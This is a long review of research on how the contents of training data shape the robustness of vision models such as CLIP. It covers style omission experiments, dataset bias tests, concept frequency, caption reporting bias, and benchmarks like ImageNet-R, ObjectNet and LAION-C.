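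The result was LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs and photograph-like images. A second, equally strict filter produced LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The researchers left out the other 127 million or so images because they could not confidently assign them to either set. They also cleaned the test sets, which contained some images of the wrong type. Their classifiers labeled about 10% of the images in ImageNet-R, a standard test of renditions, as natural.

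They then trained CLIP from scratch with a ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer, on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set of 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
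| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. The design, training procedure and number of images were the same, so the large difference must come from the swap. Far fewer renditions were enough for most of the benefit. The random sample, with an estimated 8 to 14% renditions, scored only 2.5 points lower than the set with 16 million, which was 28% renditions. Some of the sample's ambiguous images probably helped too, since many of them combine photographic and drawn elements.

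The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. For each size, they divided the accuracy of the model trained on LAION-Natural by that of a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. A ratio of 1 would mean that removing the other images did not reduce accuracy. The ratio was around 1 or higher on natural images, but around 0.4 on most tests of renditions.

The ratio stayed much the same from 4 million images to 57 million. It should have risen towards 1 as the sets grew if a large enough variety of photographs could replace drawings. Extra photographs may still help models recognise drawings, because the ratio stays constant whenever both models improve in proportion.

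Photographs alone taught the network a good deal about drawings. The tests had between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would give at most 0.5%, far below the network's 17.8%. The researchers also started with photograph sets of different sizes and gradually added renditions. The more photographs a set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. It seems to have learned much of what a violin looks like from photographs and needed comparatively few drawings to apply that knowledge to a new style.

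The best ratio of renditions to photographs is less clear, because the paper gives it as 1:1 to 3:1 in a caption and as 1:3 to 1:1 in the main text. The two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared the models by effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The photograph-trained CLIP matched the ordinary one on unusual photographs, but on renditions its effective robustness was much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet. When the researchers removed the images that didn't look natural from ImageNet and trained ResNet-50 on the rest, it did not differ significantly from a ResNet-50 trained on an equally large random part of ImageNet. The few renditions in ImageNet therefore had no visible effect, whereas in the experiment with paired digits and vehicles, 1% mismatched pictures had been enough to make a hidden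 feature recoverable.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the filter is imperfect. If 2% of LAION-Natural is not natural, it contains over a million stray images. If the filter's precision was 95%, as it was on a separate test set, there are nearly three million. Any drawings among them would have helped the photograph-trained model, so its score without any drawings could be lower still. But the researchers did not balance the objects in their two collections. If some objects are common in drawings and rare in photographs, part of the 24-point difference is due to missing objects rather than missing style.

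### Partial exposure to a style

Few real collections lack a style completely, but more often they contain sketches of some objects and not of others. Kempf and colleagues studied this case with DomainNet, which has 345 object classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles. They added DomainNet images to ImageNet-Captions and trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on four mixtures. In each run, they chose one of the five styles other than photographs as the test style. They tested the model on 15 classes in that style, including lions, pizzas and saxophones, with all 345 class names as possible answers.

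All four mixtures included photographs of every class. The first contained little else. The second added every style except the test style, and the third added the test style, but only for the 330 classes outside the test. The fourth included both additions. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on data that included the 15 test classes in the test style. For each test style, they kept the amount of data roughly equal, with slightly less in the first mixture. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

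| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, the four other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
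| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Kempf and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on sketches it had never seen from 19.5% to 30.1% by adding other styles to its training data. When they added the styles one by one, clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and doodles helped little or even slightly reduced accuracy. When the model was tested on paintings instead, adding other styles made almost no difference. Paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, so a model trained on photographs may have less to gain there from clip art and sketches.

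Seeing sketches of the other 330 classes did not help. The small losses for sketches are within the variation between runs, but one would have expected a clear gain. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training belongs to one of those 330 classes, and lions are not among them, a model can learn that a sketch is never a lion and then misclassify sketched lions.

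To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which closed more than half of the gap to the 44.3% scored by the model that had seen sketches of those classes. The new sketches came from a different collection, which might account for some of the gain. But when they mixed the two kinds of sketch and gradually reduced the number of sketched classes that were also possible answers, accuracy rose with each reduction. A classifier trained on labels instead of captions had the same weakness.

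Kempf and colleagues suggest that this finding may also explain why removing near-duplicates did so little harm in 2023. That training set still contained millions of renditions of other things, which resembles the favourable case here. They note that other factors could be involved.

The model failed in a different way on doodles. After training on the fourth mixture, it recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other classes. About half the training captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", so the researchers tried captions that never did. The model's final features for doodles then lay closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on doodles from the other classes fell to 0.7%. In the intermediate layers, doodles still shared fewer units with other styles than those styles shared with each other. The model had apparently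 learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned about lions from photographs didn't help it recognise a doodled lion.

When the researchers put back between 5% and 80% of the withheld classes' images in the test style, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line for most styles, so adding only a few of the missing images did not solve the problem. Doodles were the exception, since the first few images brought the largest gains.

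The main pattern held with two kinds of vision transformer, a different training objective and larger collections of captioned images, though the gains were often smaller. The largest collection, CC12M, has about 10 million images, many of them sketches and clip art. The supposedly photographs-only model scored 48.3% on sketches when trained with CC12M, compared with 19.6% with ImageNet-Captions. The greater size surely helped, but the non-photographic images probably did too. When the training data included the four other styles, partial exposure no longer lowered accuracy on sketches, which was 51.7% with it and 51.2% without it. The researchers attribute this to the sketches and clip art already in CC12M. That can't be the whole explanation, because partial exposure still lowered accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 41.7% when the other styles were left out.

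Kempf and colleagues found that classifiers trained on labels also improved as the range of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently more accurate. This is a reason to qualify the conclusion that only the images matter. They attribute CLIP's advantage to the richer information in captions, citing other research.

### Models too large to retrain

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 hours on a powerful graphics processor to train some 28 models, each on at most 57 million images. The public collection LAION-2B has roughly 35 times as many. They expect their result to hold at that scale because the ratio of 0.4 was stable over a fourteenfold increase in data, which is reasonable evidence but still requires extrapolation. They also expect it to hold for other domains, which they did not test. Leaving out a drawing style may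 have little in common with leaving out images from a type of medical scanner, and a filter is harder to build when people can't easily agree on which images belong to the domain.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget some of what it had learned, rather than retrain it from scratch. They continued its training on 595,000 ordinary captioned images while adjusting its image encoder so that a small classifier could not tell DomainNet pictures from random noise. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned images alone.

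Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 57.2% in the control and 45.5% after unlearning, and on its doodles it fell from 8.2% to 0.3%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the procedure damaged abilities it was supposed to preserve. On ImageNet-Sketch, a different collection of sketches, accuracy barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.7%. The model got worse at DomainNet's sketches without losing its general ability to recognize sketches, which makes it a poor substitute for a model trained without sketches.

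## Counting what training sets contain

Retraining a model without sketches shows what the sketches contributed, but it takes a lot of compute and can only test omissions somebody has already thought of. Examining the training data directly takes less compute and can also reveal unsuspected gaps. Because 400 million images are too many to look through by eye, researchers either train a classifier to tell collections apart or count how often particular things occur.

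### Guessing where an image came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, point out that measuring a collection's bias against the visual world would require a sample of that world, which would be another collection with its own biases. They therefore compared collections with one another. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections and trained simple classifiers to guess which collection new images came from. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

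Some of the differences were deliberate, because some collections specialised in whole scenes and others in single objects. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the right source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find cars, each on one of six collections. They scored each classifier by average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. But this gap reflects the difficulty of the test pictures as well as the narrowness of the training data. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on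 the other collections, because two of them were very easy.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the guessing test with three much larger collections: YFCC, CC12M and DataComp (about a billion filtered web images). After training on a million images from each, a modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

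As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate collections. A network could memorise which image belonged to which sample if there were few enough images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The 84.7% accuracy must therefore come from real differences between the collections. Liu and He described the nature of these differences as "largely unclear".

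Image size may help classifiers tell datasets apart. A network needs all its input images to be the same size, so engineers shrink or enlarge them, and this leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) gave three different networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures that were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers shrank all the real images to 112 pixels and enlarged them again, which disturbs the traces, accuracy at identifying an image's dataset fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

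Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference between the result and the original. New networks identified the source of these difference images 88 to 89% of the time. They take this as proof that the traces alone are enough to identify the source, but the difference images also contain the edges of objects, which are part of the content.

To measure content separately, they sorted the images into three groups using DINOv2's features, without telling the program where any image came from. Under the best matching of groups to collections, 47% of the images were in the right group, which is not far above chance. This figure probably understates the differences in content, because the program groups images by whatever varies most among them. Two collections can contain very different proportions of beaches and handbags without forming separate groups.

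In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used a vision-language model to describe each image, then trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. It identified the correct source 64 to 66% of the time. Traces of resizing can hardly explain this, since the descriptions contain no pixels. A classifier given only a list of the ImageNet objects in each image reached 52%, and one given only the image's average colour reached 48.5%, mainly because YFCC images are darker. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp focuses on single objects because it was filtered to favour images similar to ImageNet's.

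A high score in the guessing test shows that collections differ, but not necessarily in coverage. Saleknia and Sabokrou used a program to raise the resolution of DataComp images, then trained a classifier to tell the new versions from the originals. It was right 95% of the time, although both sets showed the same things. A low score does not show that coverage is good either. The random samples of YFCC were indistinguishable, yet all of them lacked whatever YFCC lacks. The test also cannot detect gaps that most collections share, such as a shortage of pictures from some parts of the world.

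Liu and He offer some evidence that the differences matter for training. They trained networks without labels on each of six collections, and the network trained on a given collection performed best on it. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the best average result.

### The frequency of a concept

To count what a training set contains, researchers first need to know what to count. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests of vision-language models and image generators. Most were objects, such as "tench" and "hat", but some were scenes or activities.

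The researchers counted each concept in five training collections, each containing between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. For the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and built an index of which captions contained each word. A multi-word concept counted as present if a caption contained all its words. For the images, they used RAM++, a network that tags a picture with every concept it detects from a given list. The main count included a pair only if the concept appeared in both the image and the caption.

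Requiring a concept to appear in both the image and the caption changes the counts, because captions often describe something other than the picture. In 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in a 15-million-image part of YFCC, the image and its caption had none of the concepts in common. RAM++ may still miss rare objects, and the counts leave out any concept that no test includes. They also don't distinguish a photograph of a violin from a drawing of one.

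Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models. On average, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

Here b is the gain from having ten times as many pairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is 10 percentage points and a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after seeing 1,000 examples.

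| Matching pairs | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | |
| 10,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 900,000 |

If those 1,000 pairs came from a collection of 400 million, reaching 60% by collecting more pairs in the same way would take a collection of 400 billion. A targeted search would need to find only the other 999,000, if that many exist. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and in some of the plots accuracy dips slightly for the most common concepts.

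In every collection, a few concepts were extremely common and over two-thirds were very rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each collection. The correlation between the collections' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so adding a second web collection to the first will tend to leave the same gaps.

To test models on rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, though, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models that scored higher on ImageNet.

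It is less certain that rarity causes the errors. The formula compares different concepts, and the rare ones may also be harder to recognize. The tropical kingbird, another of the 290, is uncommon on the web but also looks much like other kingbirds. A model might confuse these species even after seeing many examples of each.

Udandarao and colleagues checked the trend in two ways. First, they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower, but the trend was the same, so near-copies of test images don't explain it. Second, they found the trend in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, which had a deliberately different mix of concepts. This is some evidence against the idea that rare concepts are merely harder, because a concept's difficulty should not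 change with the mix. But neither check varied the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else fixed.

Kempf and colleagues came closer to doing so when they put back withheld images and found that, in most styles, accuracy rose linearly rather than logarithmically with the number of images. But the restored images added one style of objects that the model already knew from photographs, so the two results may not conflict.

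*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends the counts to pictures of objects that never appeared together in training, though each appeared without the others. It reports that how often the individual objects appeared in training also predicts CLIP's performance on these pictures, across models of different sizes. If so, a missing combination hurts performance less when its objects are common in the training data.

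### What people leave out of captions

Because of reporting bias, a concept can be plain to see in millions of images and still be missing from their captions. Kamath and colleagues used theories of conversation to predict which kinds of information people would leave out. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than their listeners need. Kamath and colleagues identified four kinds of information that people following these rules would rarely put in a caption:

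- **Position.** "A cat left of a dog" gives the arrangement an importance that it rarely has, and it is unclear whose left is meant. People do mention position for a small object beside a large one, so "a poster above a bed" is more natural than "a bed under a poster".
- **Number.** Counting six cats takes effort, and "a group of cats" is usually enough.
- **Negation.** People seldom have a reason to name something that a picture lacks, and negative sentences take longer to understand.
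- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to mention that the ball will fall afterwards. In other pictures the writer doesn't know what came before or after.

The researchers searched training captions for keywords such as "left of", "under", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Besides LAION-2B, they searched COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that paid annotators captioned, and the training text of two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers read 100 hits of each type in each collection and estimated how many captions used the keyword to describe something visible in the picture.

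| Text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The rough estimate of 0.1% for position covers only the phrases "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", not every way of describing where something is. Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it hardly ever described a position in their samples and more often appeared in "on sale" or "on demand".

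Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, which would be plenty for most objects. Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why it may not be enough for words like "before" and "left of". Black shoes and a black horse share a colour, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning from one example helps less with the next. CLIP's training objective also rarely requires the model to use such words. To match a picture with "a cat left of a dog" among many captions, it usually only has to find the caption that mentions a cat and a dog. A model trained with a different objective might therefore learn more from the same captions.

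### Whether the missing words explain the failures

Kamath and colleagues tested CLIP models on pictures of two household objects, each with four captions that differed only in the position they described. The models picked the right caption 26 to 31% of the time, where chance is 25%. When choosing between "before" and "after", they were right 52 to 59% of the time, where chance is 50%.

CLIP models scored 12 to 13% on negation, below the 25% expected by chance. They had to choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which named a property the object lacked. A model that ignores the word "not" would be expected to do this badly, because the other three captions describe the object correctly without it. The models did better on counting, scoring 43 to 64% against a chance level of 11%. This may be because numbers are the most common of the four categories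 in LAION's captions, but the pictures in the counting test also came from LAION, so the models may have seen them before.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The researchers compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. Larger models and more data didn't improve results on position or time, and helped very little with negation. Counting improved, but slowly. The researchers extrapolate that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

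Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't overcome reporting bias, though they acknowledge that such trends can break at much larger scales. All 32 models also had the same training objective and learned from the same kind of web captions, so the study provides little evidence about scaling other models. The larger of two LLaVA-1.5 models, for example, did much better than the smaller one on position, scoring 61.7% against 37.6%, but not on any other skill.

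Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either. A CLIP model trained with them scored 27.4% on position, compared with 30.6% for a model of the same size trained on LAION's English captions. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit this information, which is plausible, but one model is limited evidence for it.

Frequency doesn't always predict which model does better. Molmo's training text expresses position less than half as often as LLaVA-1.5's, yet the two Molmo models scored 75.5% and 87.6% on position. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo also learned from coordinates of objects in images, which a keyword search can't find. Several models with partly or wholly undisclosed training data did better still. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on position, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 98.5%. Their developers may have added data about position,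 or another part of the training may have made the difference, but outsiders can't tell without the data. These three 2024 models scored only 22 to 46% on negation.

The researchers also tested whether people leave this information out by habit or because it is hard to put into words. They had annotators caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. One set was COCO's own, one came from LLaVA-1.5, one came from PixMo (Molmo's caption collection), and the last asked explicitly for all four kinds of information. The table gives the number of captions out of 100 that truly expressed each kind.

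| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can evidently write such captions when asked. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions asked for positions and counts, and those are mostly what people supplied. The comparison for time is less fair, because COCO's instructions told annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Adding a 50-word minimum to COCO's instructions roughly doubled the share of captions with positions and numbers, but produced none with negation or time.

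This experiment changed the captions but did not train a model on them. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to collect a large new training set, so they approximated one for counting. They further trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. They trained a second copy on the same number of ordinary examples, about 7% of which involved counting.

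Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4% with the extra counting data and to 50.7% with the ordinary data. Both copies started from the same model and trained on the same amount, so this comparison is better evidence of cause than a correlation between frequency and accuracy. The larger gain also shows that the model's design doesn't prevent it from counting better.

The effect is small, however. The 3.7-point difference between the two copies is about 19 of the 507 test pictures, and the paper gives the original model's accuracy as 48.9% in one place and 49.8% in another. The extra examples also came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions, instead of from newly written captions. Practice at answering "how many?" may help a model more than captions that happen to mention a number. The result also doesn't show whether the model's visual features improved or its readout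 learned to use them better. Most of the errors remained after the extra training, and missing numbers in captions may not be their only cause, since a model may also answer with a typical number instead of the one in the picture.

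## Test sets built to differ from the training data

Counting images can show that a training set has few drawings of violins, but not how many errors the shortage causes. Researchers measure those errors by testing models on images that differ from the training data in a known way. The best-known test sets of this kind are for networks trained on ImageNet.

### Five tests for ImageNet models

ImageNetV2 differs least from ImageNet. To build it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected about 10,000 new test pictures, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that the pictures come from the same website, Flickr, and the same period. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave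 and colleagues tested 78 standard ImageNet models on both sets. All scored lower on the new pictures, although people do about equally well on both sets.

The models ranked almost the same on the new pictures as on the old ones, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old pictures came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. The drop in accuracy more likely comes from small differences between the two sets of pictures than from engineers tuning their models to the old test. Such tuning would probably have made the newest models lose the most.

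ObjectNet deliberately varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of everyday objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in the 113 categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The best models of the time scored about 40 to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), argues that many of the scenes are cluttered, so a model may name another object in the picture instead of failing to recognise the intended one. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites evidence that models do much better when they see the object alone, and attributes the difference to unfamiliar backgrounds. But isolating an object removes both the background and the other objects, so the improvement doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

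ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. The original scoring divides a model's error by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so a score of 50% means half as many errors. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that many models did well on ImageNet but struggled with these pictures, and that some training methods raised scores only because they used distortions similar to those in the test. An extension described in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) therefore adds ten distortions that look different from the original ones.

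The other two tests are ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white sketches. CLIP's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), included both in a group of seven test sets of unaltered images. A ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network, made five times as many mistakes on the seven sets as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the seven sets by up to 75%.

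### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A model can do better on sketches simply because it is better at recognising everything. To allow for this, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from a model's ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the scores of standard models, on scales that stretch the values near 0 and 100%.

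Suppose, using invented numbers, that standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy score 55% on a shifted test, and those with 90% score 70%.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| B | 80% | 65% | 55% | +10 points |
| C | 90% | 68% | 70% | −2 points |

Models A and B are equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but B is much more accurate on shifted ones. C is the most accurate of the three on shifted pictures, but its accuracy there is still slightly lower than its accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict.

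High effective robustness doesn't always make a model more useful. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy so much that its accuracy on the shifted frames also fell, by an average of 8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On newly collected test sets, the best effective robustness among accurate models was about 2 points. One network trained on 300 million Google images gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same images lost 0.23. Robustness to artificial distortions was at best a weak guide to robustness on unaltered images, so a good score on ImageNet-C is little evidence that a model will do well on ObjectNet.

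CLIP's gains were much larger, but they depend partly on the choice of ordinary test. ImageNet's pictures are more like an ImageNet model's training data than like CLIP's, so ImageNet accuracy may understate how well CLIP does on images like those it was trained on. The accuracy expected of CLIP on the shifted test is then too low, which makes CLIP look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) took account of accuracy on several ordinary tests that covered the training data of all the models, and CLIP's advantage shrank.

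CLIP's robustness seems to depend partly on its training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. These models typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted test sets. Robust CLIP models also became less robust after further training on ImageNet, but kept some of their advantage.

### Accuracy on the line

In practice, the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is often very regular, although the bounds in domain adaptation theory allow almost any relation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, again on stretched scales, and the points fell close to a straight line for many pairs of test sets.

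R², which measures fit, is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training data. The fit was looser for animal photographs from new camera traps, at 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch.

Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more images from the same source moved it along the line but not above it. This agrees with what Uselis and colleagues found when they added images without adding combinations. More images of the same kind can raise both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift, but a model with a given ordinary accuracy still loses about as much under the shift.

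Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the trend. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, broke it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The trend also failed on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the model has to detect tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

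Models that score higher on ordinary pictures can even score lower on shifted ones. This happens when some models rely more than others on the background, and the background helps on ordinary pictures but misleads on shifted ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and retrained the readout of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The versions differed very little in ordinary accuracy, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers also trained readouts to rely on different features.

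Teney and colleagues examined why earlier studies had missed the inverse pattern, in which accuracy on shifted data falls as ordinary accuracy rises. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. An engineer who keeps the version with the best ordinary accuracy may therefore discard the one that is most accurate on shifted data.

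*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when training data combines wrong labels with irrelevant features, a larger training set can raise accuracy on ordinary test data while lowering it on shifted test data.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on average on a new test set while doing worse on some groups of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a program to search for such groups. Such a search is likely to find something in any large test set, but some of the groups made up more than half of the set, and the researchers report that their images had related content. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, in this work, some of the models that were best at reading chest X-rays at one hospital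 were the worst for up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average performance there was high.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many standard test sets contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on shortcuts. If so, a positive correlation between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on these test sets can't show that shortcuts are harmless.

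*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check, without labelling the shifted images, whether models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted images follow a line. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on each set. If the two rates of agreement follow a line, the accuracies usually follow the same one, so an engineer can estimate a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the ordinary ones.

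### LAION-C and the problem of familiar distortions

All five tests depend on the model not having trained on the kind of image they contain. That was roughly true of ImageNet models, but web collections are full of drawings, the domain contamination that Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed. These collections also contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, and Li and colleagues easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's. Many current models average around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, and the scores no longer separate the strongest ones well.

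A model may recognise an object in a distorted image without being able to identify the distortion. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 vision-language models on identifying distortions, a task on which random guessing would score 25%. All of them scored above 44% on types of blur, but their scores on changes in brightness ranged from 19.4% to 59.2%.

To replace ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues looked for distortions too strange to be common even on the web. They started with a larger pool, found that current models handled the simpler ones, and kept six that were harder.

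| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Mildest to strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other photographs of a similar colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short, slanted strokes | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 shifted parts |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | By 50 to as much as 255 brightness steps |
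| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers it with small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |

The test set contains 131,040 distorted images, made from 4,368 ImageNet test pictures in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. The strongest level of each distortion was chosen so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance.

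In the human experiment, nineteen students sat in a dark cabin and viewed 600 pictures each. Every picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the students then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions first and earned a bonus for doing well. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels, and chance is about 6%. EVA-G and EVA-02 are large vision transformers.

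| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | EVA-02 | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
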